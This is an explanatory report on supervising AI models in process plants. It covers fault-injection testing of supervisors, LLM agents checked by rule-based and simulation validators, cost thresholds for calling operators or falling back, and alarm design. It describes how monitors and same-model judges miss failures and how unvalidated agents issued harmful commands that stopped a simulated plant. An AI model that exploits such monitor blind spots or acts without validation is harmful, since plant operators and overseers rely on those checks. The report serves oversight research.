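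Repeating each test many times also gives a more precise estimate of how often a supervisor misses a failure. If it catches all of 20 injected drifts, its miss rate for drifts of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) uses 500 simulated runs for each of 20 Tennessee Eastman faults. Catching all 500 runs of a fault would lower that limit to 0.6%. The lower limit would apply only to the fault as simulated, and more runs would not show whether the supervisor catches faults that the testers did not think to inject.

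Mascha tested the Osram system by shifting and rotating weld images by amounts that changed at random moments, and removing the distortion whenever the supervisor requested a repair. Without repairs, accuracy, averaged equally over good and defective welds, fell to 63.5%. With the supervisor it was 96.2%, close to the 97.1% achieved without distortion, and the supervisor requested only 4 repairs. A detector that used the inspection model's own confidence reached the same accuracy but requested 14. Four repairs at fixed intervals gave 84.9%, so much of the benefit came from the timing of the repairs. In a separate test with images from a different camera, the supervisor recognised 97.3% as unfamiliar and the confidence-based detector 80.8%. Mascha works for Osram and tested his own design, so an outside evaluation like LNE's would make the results more convincing.

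The reactor model's output changes the process that the supervisor measures, whereas a weld model's verdict does not affect the next photograph. Recorded data is therefore a poor test of the reactor's supervisor. If engineers add the sensor drift to an old recording, the purity reading climbs from 99.2% to 99.7% over five days, and almost any supervisor will flag it. In the live plant, the deployed model responds to the drift by raising the temperature, which keeps the reading at 99.2%. Engineers have to test the supervisor by injecting the drift into a simulation in which the deployed model can respond.

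*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* argues for testing the supervisor and the model as a pair. Separate scores do not show whether the outputs the supervisor accepts are good enough, or how many it must reject to make them so. For example, the invented detector flags about 59 shifts in 1,000 and misses one failure among the other 941. Checking the flagged shifts, 6% of the total, lowers the failure rate among unchecked shifts from 1% to about 0.1%. A plant manager can weigh the lower failure rate against the amount of checking, but both figures apply only to that pair of systems. Mascha's system retrains the supervisor and recalculates the limits whenever it retrains its inspection model, and each such change requires a new round of injected faults.

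## Can an agent built on a language model supervise a plant?

A statistical monitor can flag the drifting purity sensor in the reactor, but somebody still has to work out the cause and choose a response. Much of the information they need is in text and drawings, such as operating procedures, maintenance records, piping diagrams and alarm lists. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can process this material. Engineers make it an agent by connecting it to software tools that let it fetch readings, search documents and issue commands. After the monitor flags the sensor, an agent could list the possible causes, ask for a laboratory sample to tell them apart and propose, in plain words, returning the set point to 180 °C until the result arrives.

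*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives alarm floods as one reason to build such agents. When many alarms sound in quick succession, operators must decide what to do while matching incomplete evidence to the plant's layout and operating mode, and some shifts have more expertise than others.

The agents in this research monitor and send commands to a plant, not another AI model. Because an agent is itself a deployed model and can be wrong, researchers put a separate program, called a validator, between the agent and the plant to accept or reject each proposed action. This makes the validator closer to an AI supervisor than the agent is.

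### From a flag to a command

Recent designs follow much the same sequence. A conventional detector, such as a principal component monitor, flags a possible fault. The agent retrieves information about the affected equipment, lists likely causes and proposes an action. A validator then checks the proposal. If it rejects the proposal, it returns the reasons and the agent can try again. An accepted action goes to the control system, where the ordinary controllers and the safety instrumented system keep working as before.

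The agent needs retrieval because a language model's general training does not cover which pump backs up which in a particular plant. Searching documents for the name of a failed pump may not be enough, since the recovery can depend on a chain of facts from several places. For example, the chain might be that the pump returns liquid to the top of a distillation column, the column overheats without it, a spare pump is available, and a certain command starts the spare. A knowledge graph stores each item as a node and each relation as a link, so software can follow the chain.

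The graph in *OperAItor* has 680 nodes and 1,157 links, and the agent receives only an extract of it. Retrieval starts from the three most likely faults, the active alarms, any failed pumps, any controllers at the end of their range, and the measurements that contributed most to the flag. It then follows the links one step in each direction and adds the commands that act on whatever it finds.

Vyas and colleagues divide monitoring, planning and the choice of commands among several agents. The agents plan a low-risk path from the faulty state back to an acceptable one. Fixed rules and a simulation then test the commands against the plant's interlocks (automatic protective actions) and operating limits. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety fallback takes control.

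The team tested the design on a simulated batch mixer, which needs discrete commands such as opening a valve, and a simulated stirred reactor under PID control, which needs adjusted set points. Using two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the agents found valid recoveries in the time each process allowed. Single units are a fairly easy test, because in a larger plant a sensible correction to one unit can disrupt the next. Two of the same researchers, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London, built *OperAItor* around a plant with connected units.

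### Twenty faults in a simulated acetone plant

The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps (one running and one spare in each) and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The agent can change set points within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It cannot retune the controllers or override an interlock.

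Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, including failed pumps, a leaking drum, loss of cooling and a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. In those 18, the faults lasted at least ten minutes past the point where the plant would have stopped without an agent, so an agent had to keep the plant running through the faults and then let it recover.

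The agents' diagnoses were usually accurate. At the first flag, a rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time. However, they chose from a catalogue of known faults that included every injected fault. The scenarios therefore did not test unlisted faults, where a language model's broad training might help most.

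The experiments compare five ways of handling an action the agent proposes. With no validator, the plant receives any command that the interface can carry out. With a language-model judge, a second call to the same model reviews the proposal. A simulation validator copies the plant, runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed action, and compares the result with that of doing nothing. A rule-based validator, built on the ADMIT framework, requires the agent to submit a record with each action. Fixed rules check that the record is complete, cites evidence from a trusted log and names the hazard. They also check that the action is within the agent's authority and follows the operating procedure. The agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. The fifth option combines these rules with a 30-minute simulation.

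This added simulation calculates a safety margin for each important quantity. For an upper limit L, a normal value s₀ and a predicted value s, the margin is

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The validator rejects an action if the prediction crosses a limit, or if the lowest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. The invented reactor normally runs at 180 °C, and it trips at 210 °C. If the temperature would peak at 195 °C with no action, the lowest margin is 0.5, so the validator would reject any plan predicted to take the reactor above 201 °C.

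Each combination of model and validator went through the 20 scenarios once on an event-driven schedule, in which the model decided once and then again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The combinations with GPT-5 nano also went through the scenarios once on a repeated schedule, in which the model could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. The table gives the number of plant stops, with the average time per decision in brackets.

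| Model and schedule | No validator | Language-model judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
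| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

For the three stronger models on the event-driven schedule, most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Stops fell from 18 to between 5 and 8 with every validator, and because each combination was run only once, a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The faults cost an estimated $399,000 without an agent, and the best combination saved $265,000 of that. But about 90% of the loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings mostly reflect the drop in stops.

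Nearly every combination failed in seven scenarios, four with a loss of cooling at the column's condenser and three with a leaking drum. In eight of the other eleven scenarios that stopped without an agent, at least one pump had failed while its spare was available. Starting the spare is the obvious response, and a conventional automatic changeover could do it without a language model. The researchers compared the agents only with no intervention, so it is unclear how the agents would compare with such a changeover or a trained operator.

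Validators made more difference on the repeated schedule, where the agent had more chances to do harm. GPT-5 nano had nine stops without a validator and five with either the simulation or the rule-based validator. In one scenario, liquid was leaking from the drum that collects condensed product at the top of the column. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's level set point, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes, when it would have lasted 46 with no agent. The simulation validator selected a plan that cut the feed and the demand on the drum, and the plant ran until the leak ended.

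Having the same model judge its own proposed actions was less useful. On the repeated schedule, adding the judge raised the number of stops from 9 to 11 with GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The judge approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have prevented them. Because both calls use the same model, they may share errors.

Llama improved most with the rule-based validator, from 13 stops to 7. When a single pump failed, Llama issued no command without a validator, but with the rule-based one it started the spare within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required record and the feedback on rejected proposals guided the model towards a usable command. Blocking bad commands cannot explain the improvement in this case, because Llama had issued no commands without a validator.

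The number of rejections is a poor measure of a validator. With GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule, the simulation accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, because it tested for a full recovery. That combination still had only five stops, because the validator could send the best partial remedy instead. The rules more often rejected faulty records, such as those with procedure steps in the wrong order or evidence that was not in the log. In a separate test, a program submitted a deliberately inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the rules blocked 12. Approval under the rules is therefore weak evidence that an action is admissible, and the rules do not predict its physical effect.

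More information did not consistently improve decisions either. The researchers added descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual and notes on how the process behaves to six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of the drum and back to the column while the drum was running empty.

In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the best course may have been to escalate promptly or shut the plant down in a controlled way. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a list of single actions open to the agent and found none that would keep the plant within its limits, although a combination of actions might have worked. Their reference policy, which picks the safest admissible action, escalated in all four scenarios. An agent gets no credit in the count of plant stops for recognising such a case.

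### The kiln sensor that no model questioned

A trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, had a much worse result. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, AI agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill and were supposed to diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, which led to damaged timber. None of the models identified the fault, and no alarm sounded.

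The magazine does not name the models, describe their tools or give the number of runs, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasises the tools, because an agent can notice only what its tools let it see. The trial is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. The funding agency Vinnova's project page, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, gives an end date of April 2029, so there is time for a fuller account.

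The kiln and acetone plant results are compatible because the agents had different jobs. In *OperAItor*, a statistical monitor or an alarm triggered the agent, so it never had to notice a fault unprompted. The sensor fault was also far easier to detect, because the pressure reading was off by a constant 1.2 bar in a reactor that normally runs at 3 bar. In a separate test, the monitor confirmed this error within a minute. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm the most gradual fault in those tests, a vent valve that lost capacity over ten minutes. An agent that can choose the right pump after a fault is flagged may still be unable to spot a slow drift in plausible readings.

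Together, the trials favour leaving detection to methods such as the cumulative-sum test and calling the agent afterwards. They do not show whether the agents at RISE would have blamed the sensor if a detector had alerted them that the moisture reading no longer fitted the other measurements. A trial with such a detector would help to show whether the agents failed to notice the mismatch or noticed it but failed to diagnose the cause.

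RISE's response is to give agents more context. A temperature of 50 degrees can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system, so the institute is developing ways to label each reading with what the sensor measures, where it is, the unit and the plausible range. These labels would help an agent reject absurd values but, like any range check, would do little to detect slow drift.

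### What a simulated plant leaves out

The acetone plant's simulated clock stopped while the agent and validator worked, so some of the recoveries might have come too late on a running clock. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later unless somebody acts. GPT-5 nano with the rule-based validator averaged 28 seconds per decision, which leaves ample time. Mistral 7B with the simulation validator averaged 405 seconds (nearly 6.8 minutes), so its command to start the spare pump could have arrived just as the plant was stopping. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but each plant would have to measure it on its own equipment.

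The simulation validator also had an advantage that no real plant can offer, because its digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the true state, including the active faults. A real twin has to start from measurements. If the invented reactor's twin started from the false purity of 99.2%, it would predict 99.1% after another degree of heating, and the validator would approve the change while the true purity fell from 98.7% to 98.6%. The simulation's interlocks also read true values, so no sensor fault could disable them as the stuck gauge disabled the alarms at Buncefield.

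In the simulation, the diagrams and the data for the rule-based validator also matched the equipment, because they came from the simulator's own definitions. Vyas and colleagues note that in real plants this knowledge is spread across diagrams, interlock lists, maintenance records and other documents. If engineers have moved a valve without updating the drawing, a knowledge graph built from the drawing will be wrong, and a validator that relies on the same graph may approve the resulting mistake.

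Suppliers are nonetheless preparing agents for real plants. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* covers an October 2026 announcement of agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions. Verdict's *ABB, Cognite partner to enhance industrial workflows with agentic AI* describes a plan by the control-systems company ABB and the software firm Cognite to add agents on top of ABB's alarm and safety-management software. Aker BP, the operator of the Yggdrasil fields, will be the first customer. Neither article includes trial results. When agents can initiate actions, the choice of validator is important, and so is the line between critical decisions and the rest, which the Schneider Electric announcement does not define.

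Better simulations could settle some of these questions before anyone tries such an agent on a working plant. The code for *OperAItor* is public, so other researchers could add a slow sensor drift, let the clock run and start the twin from measured values. Vyas and Mercangöz plan tests with an imperfect twin, a running clock and repeated runs, but do not mention slow drift.

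## When should the AI supervisor call a person, and what should it do until someone answers?

An AI supervisor that suspects a failure can stay silent and keep watching, call the operator, or switch the plant to a fallback and tell the operator afterwards. The best choice depends on the likelihood of a failure, the drawbacks of each action, and how much of the damage the operator could still prevent.

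### Putting a price on each option

Suppose that a failure of the reactor's deployed model costs $100,000 in spoiled product if nobody deals with it. A call costs $200 for the operator's time and an extra laboratory sample. Fallback costs $5,000, because the reactor makes less product at a cautious 180 °C until somebody has found the fault. Fallback averts the whole loss. An operator who gets a call averts 80% of it on average, since some operators will reach the wrong conclusion or act too late. If p is the probability that the model is failing, the expected costs in dollars are

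silence = 100,000p

call = 200 + 20,000p

fallback = 5,000

The 20,000 is the fifth of the loss that the operator fails to avert. Calling is cheaper than silence when the failure probability p is above 0.25%, because 200 + 20,000p is then less than 100,000p. Fallback is cheaper than calling when p is above 24%, because 5,000 is then less than 200 + 20,000p.

The first limit is so low because a call costs little compared with the loss it can prevent. At a probability of 1%, not calling costs $1,000 on average and calling costs $400, so the supervisor should call even though 99 in 100 such calls will find nothing wrong.

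For a loss L, a call cost C, a fallback cost F and an operator who averts a share a of the loss, the limits are

call if p > C / (aL)

fall back if p > (F − C) / ((1 − a)L)

If the process moves faster and leaves the operator too little time, a might be only 30%. Calling is then better than silence above about 0.67%, and fallback is better than calling above about 6.9%. As a falls, the range in which a call is the best first move shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at a = 4%, where both limits are 5%. An automatic fallback is therefore more useful than a louder alarm when a process moves too fast for people to respond.

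### The reject rule and learning to defer

Researchers in machine learning have studied a simpler version of this choice since 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being right is above 1 − c. If the supervisor in the reactor example has no operator to call, it can only stay silent or switch to the fallback, and c is 5,000/100,000, or 0.05. It should then let the model run only while the model is more than 95% likely to be working.

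The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The reactor's supervisor likewise only has to determine whether the probability is below 0.25%, between 0.25% and 24%, or above 24%. The cost of declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This would suit a plant where a call during start-up takes the operator away from more urgent work.

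Unlike Chow's rule, learning to defer accounts for how good the person who receives the rejected case is. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system that hands over a case when the model's expected error is at least as high as the expert's. The paper also allows for a separate charge for consulting the expert. The cost of calling the reactor's operator has the same form, because it adds $200 for the consultation to the loss that the operator fails to avert.

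Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may have information that the model lacks. The reactor's operator may know, for example, that a technician worked on the purity sensor that morning. A call helps most in such cases, but the supervisor cannot identify them by itself. Learning to defer addresses this by training on records of the expert's past decisions, but a plant has few of these. With one failure per 1,000 hours, it would take more than 11 years to collect 100 examples. Engineers will usually have to estimate the operator's share from simulator exercises.

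That share can also change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that people perform equally well all day. Their simulated experts improve as they warm up, then get worse as they handle more cases. One starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses between the AI and the expert based on the case and the expert's workload so far. It was more accurate than earlier methods for the same share of human work.

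The advantage comes partly from the simulation's design, because the simulated experts tire in the way the method expects. The tasks were also image classification. Zhang and colleagues assume that only cases passed to the expert cause fatigue, but a control-room operator can tire even on a night with no calls. Fatigue would still matter in the reactor. If the operator's share fell from 80% to 50% late in a shift, the limits would move to 0.4% and 9.6%, so the supervisor should switch to fallback much sooner at 5 a.m. than at 10 p.m. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) lists other methods that cap the expert's workload or assign different costs to different kinds of error.

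### Can the supervisor trust its own probabilities?

The thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the model is failing in about 10% of the hours when the supervisor puts the probability of failure at 10%. Most detectors produce a distance or a running total, which engineers have to convert into a probability using past records or injected faults. If a conversion error makes the supervisor estimate 10% when the true probability is 40%, it will call the operator at an expected cost of $8,200, although fallback would cost $5,000. If it estimates 0.1% when the true probability is 2%, it won't call, at an expected cost of $2,000, although a call would cost $600.

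Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, consider Chow's rule inappropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as scores nearly always are. They prefer to set the threshold from measured hit and false-alarm rates. In the reactor, a call about a real failure saves $79,800 after the cost of the call, and a false alarm wastes $200. If there are 999 good hours for every bad one, it pays to make the detector more sensitive as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least 2.5 points of hits (200 × 999 / 79,800). This calculation needs a good estimate of how often the model fails, but not a probability for any single hour.

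The consultancy Adelard gives a stronger warning in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. The report describes a confidence value from inside an AI model as "at best an approximation that should not be interpreted as a probability". Engineers can compare such values with what happened, but low probabilities take a long time to check. Among 1,000 hours correctly given a 0.25% chance of failure, only two or three would contain one, too few to distinguish 0.25% from 0.1% or 0.5%.

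There is no record to draw on for unfamiliar conditions. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model has seen similar cases but cannot tell the answer, from novelty, where it has seen nothing similar. A supervisor cannot calculate a reliable probability that the model will fail on a new feedstock, but the limit for calling is low enough that engineers can justify a call if they believe the model fails in more than one in 400 such situations.

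The calculation also assumes that fallback always works. If fallback averted only 90% of the loss, the limit above which it beats calling would double to 48%. The formula also treats each decision as final, although a supervisor that stays silent now can still call in an hour. When a fault develops slowly, waiting an hour does little harm and may bring a reading that settles the question. A plant should not use these sums to decide how close to get to a fire or a release, which is a matter for the safety instrumented system.

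### Why most flags are false

If the deployed model fails once per 1,000 hours, and the AI supervisor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of hours without a failure, then only about 4.5% of its flags are true, by the earlier formula. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one false alarm every six weeks.

| False-alarm rate per hour | Flags per 1,000 hours | Share of flags that are true | Cheapest response to a flag |
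|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.9 | 4.5% | Call the operator |
| 0.5% | 5.9 | 16% | Call the operator |
| 0.095% | 1.9 | 50% | Fall back first |

The false-alarm rate therefore affects both how often the supervisor interrupts people and which response is right. With the 2% detector, falling back on every flag would cost about $105,000 per 1,000 hours, more than the one failure it was meant to prevent. With the 0.095% detector, half the flags are real, and waiting for the operator costs more than falling back immediately.

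Calling the operator 21 times per 1,000 hours costs about $4,200 and averts about $76,000 of losses, provided that the operator still averts 80% of the loss after many false alarms. Operators who keep finding nothing wrong may check less carefully. Suppose engineers could reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.095% by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then catch only 70% of failures. If the operator averts 80% of the loss at either setting, the less sensitive setting saves about $56,000 per 1,000 hours after the cost of calls, and the more sensitive one saves about $72,000. If false alarms at the more sensitive setting reduce the share of the loss that the operator averts to less than 63%, the less sensitive setting is better.

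A second check can remove false alarms without missing as many failures. If the supervisor acts only when two independent detectors agree, each with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, it catches about 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.04% of good hours. About 69% of its flags are then true, which is enough to justify falling back first. Two detectors that share a noisy thermometer would help much less, because they would often raise false alarms together.

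### What the plant falls back to

The simplest fallback for an optimiser like the reactor's is to return to conventional control. The AI supervisor blocks new set points from the deployed model and restores the 180 °C set point, while the ordinary temperature controller keeps running. This works when the purity sensor drifts, because the temperature controller doesn't use that sensor, but it would not help with a faulty thermometer.

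Holding the present set point disturbs the process less than returning to the last safe one, but it can preserve the error. If a supervisor froze the set point after five days of sensor drift, the plant would go on making unsaleable product. The last safe set point is the last one supported by independent evidence, such as the value in use when the laboratory last confirmed the purity. The control system has to store that value with its date, because a set point that was safe in March may not suit a new catalyst in June.

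A safe stop shuts off the feed and cools the reactor. The plant then no longer depends on the model, but production also stops and restarting carries its own risks, so a safe stop makes sense mainly when no set point can be trusted. Some processes cannot stop at all. A power grid has to meet demand every second, so its fallback must be another way of running.

The change of control also has to be smooth. If an AI model moves the reactor's cooling valve directly, a standby PID controller must be ready to take over. Suppose that the AI holds the valve at 60% open and the PID formula gives 35% at that moment. An immediate switch would close the valve by 25 percentage points and upset the reactor. A common cause is the integral term, which keeps adding up errors while the standby controller has no power to correct them. Engineers can avoid the jump by resetting that term at the moment of transfer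 so that the formula gives the valve's present position:

Ki·∫e dt = u(now) − Kp·e − Kd·de/dt

The PID controller then starts at 60% and moves away gradually, which engineers call bumpless transfer. With an optimiser, engineers can limit how fast the set point returns. At one degree an hour, the reactor takes five hours to go from 185 to 180 °C, and the product is below 99.0% for the first three hours. A faster return would spoil less product but disturb the process more.

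DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, let a reinforcement-learning agent run building cooling at two sites, with conventional control as a fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent recommended set points to the existing controllers and handed control back to the building's usual operating rules when it had no safe action left.

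The agent could guarantee limits on its own actions, but it could only predict whether temperatures and other readings would stay within their limits. A wrong prediction could delay the handover, and a sensor that gave false but plausible readings might never trigger it. In Google's data centres, the AI chooses cooling actions every five minutes, and a separate local control system verifies them before carrying them out, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). Such a system can reject a bad command even when the AI has detected no problem, but only if the command breaks one of the local system's rules.

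### If nobody answers

Once the AI supervisor has called, it should wait only while the operator could still prevent enough of the damage to make waiting cheaper than fallback. The $200 is already spent, so fallback's $5,000 should be compared with the expected loss from waiting, (1 − a) × 100,000p, where a is the share of the damage the operator is expected to prevent. At a failure probability of 10%, fallback becomes cheaper when a drops below 50%. If nobody is coming, a is zero and fallback is cheaper at any probability above 5%. For the reactor, this gives the following plan.

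| Probability of failure | First action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Stay silent and keep watching | No call to answer |
| 0.25% to 5% | Call the operator | Call somebody else and leave the model running |
| 5% to 24% | Call the operator | Switch to fallback before the time runs out |
| Above 24% | Switch to fallback, then tell the operator | Stay in fallback |

The 24% limit is slightly too low for a supervisor that follows this plan, because the timer prevents some of the losses that unanswered calls would otherwise cause.

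The latest time to switch to the fallback is when damage would begin, minus the time the fallback takes to work and a margin for error. In the slow-drift example, the cumulative-sum test flags the sensor after 24 hours and the product reaches its limit after 48, so the supervisor could wait most of a day, and a timer of a few hours would be ample. When the reflux pump failed in the simulated acetone plant, the plant stopped after 6.9 minutes, which left no time to look for a second operator.

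The timer should stop only when the operator decides to keep the model running or switch it off, not when he or she silences the alarm. Otherwise, silencing the alarm would also disable the fallback. A person also has to decide when the deployed model may resume control. If the supervisor restored it automatically whenever the flag cleared, the plant could switch back and forth between the model and the fallback while the fault remained.

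Adelard distinguishes error control, which stops an error from causing more harm, from error correction, which ensures that it does not happen again. Fallback only controls the error, so the purity sensor keeps drifting until a technician recalibrates it, and the plant bears the cost of cautious operation in the meantime. A person therefore still needs to answer the call after the supervisor has made the process safe.

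### Monitors and recovery paths in a nuclear plant

For AI systems in the nuclear industry, Adelard proposes three kinds of automated monitor. An environment monitor checks that the inputs and surroundings are within range. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, and a behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed bounds, such as the reactor's permitted range of set points.

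What the monitors should do depends on which of three regions the system is in. The operational envelope covers the conditions expected in normal running. The safe region covers all conditions in which the system remains safe. The effective region covers those in which its supplier knows it performs well, and is close to what other engineers call the operating envelope. Ideally, the operational envelope lies inside the other two regions. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the operational envelope but it stays safe and effective, it may recover by itself. The monitors should intervene when it leaves either the safe or the effective region.

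The drifting sensor takes the reactor out of the effective region while it is still safe. At 185 °C, the deployed model is acting on a false purity reading, but there is time to weigh calling a person against using a fallback. At 205 °C, the reactor would be past its alarm and five degrees from a trip, and it would need immediate action however well the model was predicting purity. A plant that used one alarm for both boundaries would either rush the operator over a bad sensor or leave the operator investigating a dangerous temperature when immediate action was needed.

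The regions are hard to draw in practice. Adelard warns that an AI model can fail at isolated points inside its effective region, and advises against relying heavily on monitors for unfamiliar inputs. Health monitors usually depend on the AI they check. Tight bounds on the output are easier to verify, but they sacrifice some of the benefit of using AI. They also don't show that the AI is useful, because if every output within the bounds is safe, a random number generator would pass the same test. Making the monitors more sensitive is not enough either, since spurious trips can cancel the benefit of the AI.

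Adelard expects most handovers to go to a human, because a conventional system able to do the same job would have made the AI unnecessary. That seems too pessimistic for many process plants. The reactor's conventional controller cannot maximise output as the optimiser does, but it can make acceptable product at a higher cost, which is all a fallback needs to do. Elsewhere, Adelard accepts that a non-AI backup can strengthen the case for using AI if the monitoring and handover are suitable. Without such a backup, the operator is the fallback and must be able to do the task by hand. The proposed architecture has no test results, and Adelard calls for more research into what such monitors must do.

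### A power-grid agent that asks for help

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an AI agent can warn an operator before losing control. A team that included researchers at the French grid operator RTE ran the test as a competition with 100 participants. Each agent managed part of a standard simulated grid by switching lines, rearranging substations and changing power production. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, it also disconnected, which could overload others. The agent failed if any customers lost power.

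The agents were supposed to raise an alarm when they had little confidence in their actions, and to name which of three areas was in trouble. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. To discourage constant alarms, Marot and colleagues gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. Raising an alarm is therefore riskier when the budget is low, because the agent may have none left for the next emergency. This is arguably more realistic than charging a flat $200 per call, since the tenth interruption in a shift probably does more harm than the first.

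The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. They also raised alarms before the other seven failures, but at the wrong time. The best-timed alarm came only 10 minutes ahead in six of those cases and 75 minutes ahead in the seventh. Many of the late alarms followed a sudden attack on a major line, which the agents could not have foreseen.

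Even some well-timed alarms were partly due to luck. In two scenarios, both agents gave their last alarm at about the right time because they had run out of budget, and they would probably have sent another if they could. The published scores also suggest that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area.

The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 132 simulated days that it kept the grid running. Five failures were preceded by a valid warning. That proportion is close to the 4.5% of flags that were true in the reactor example, although the comparison is not exact. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, and an operator might have wanted to know about it.

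The two agents assessed their confidence differently. The winner searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up combined simple rules with a model trained to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate, and it used up its budget more often. The winner's approach avoids having to calibrate a probability, but an agent using it will raise alarms too late if it overestimates what its actions will achieve. In both designs, the program that acted also judged whether to raise an alarm, so neither had the independence of a separate AI supervisor.

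Marot and colleagues then added a separate set of alarm rules to two other agents, one that did nothing and an expert agent that took corrective action. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios. The first rules raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. They gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for the expert agent. Further rules that simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance raised the numbers to 21 and 13. The rules worked less well for the expert agent because it solved many of the easy problems itself. They used up the alarm budget on overloads it was about to fix and had none left for the failures it could not prevent. A supervisor of a capable model therefore has to predict the model's next actions as well as monitor the plant.

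No real operator took part, so the 35 minutes and the attention budget are assumptions about people that the competition did not test. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents are not yet trustworthy enough. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, identifies GridOptions, deployed since then, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions leaves the decision to the human operator from the start. It offers several possible actions with evidence for and against each, so the operator is already weighing the options before anything goes wrong.

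## How should a warning reach the operator?

A flag from the AI supervisor arrives in a control room that already has an alarm system, which is often badly overloaded. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, chemical plants commonly have thousands of alarms a day, far more than people can handle. Whether anyone acts on the flag therefore depends partly on what other alarms are sounding at the time.

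### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2 is the American standard on alarm management. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats its definition of an alarm as a sound or visual signal that alerts the operator to "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". An older version of the definition, in Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, lacks the word "timely". Adding that word excludes conditions that can wait.

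Engineers can apply the definition to each flag by asking what the operator should do and by when. "The purity sensor may be drifting" passes this test because the operator can order a laboratory sample before the product goes out of specification. "The model's input distribution has shifted by 4%" fails because it gives the operator nothing to do. It may matter a great deal to the engineers who maintain the model, so it belongs in a report to them.

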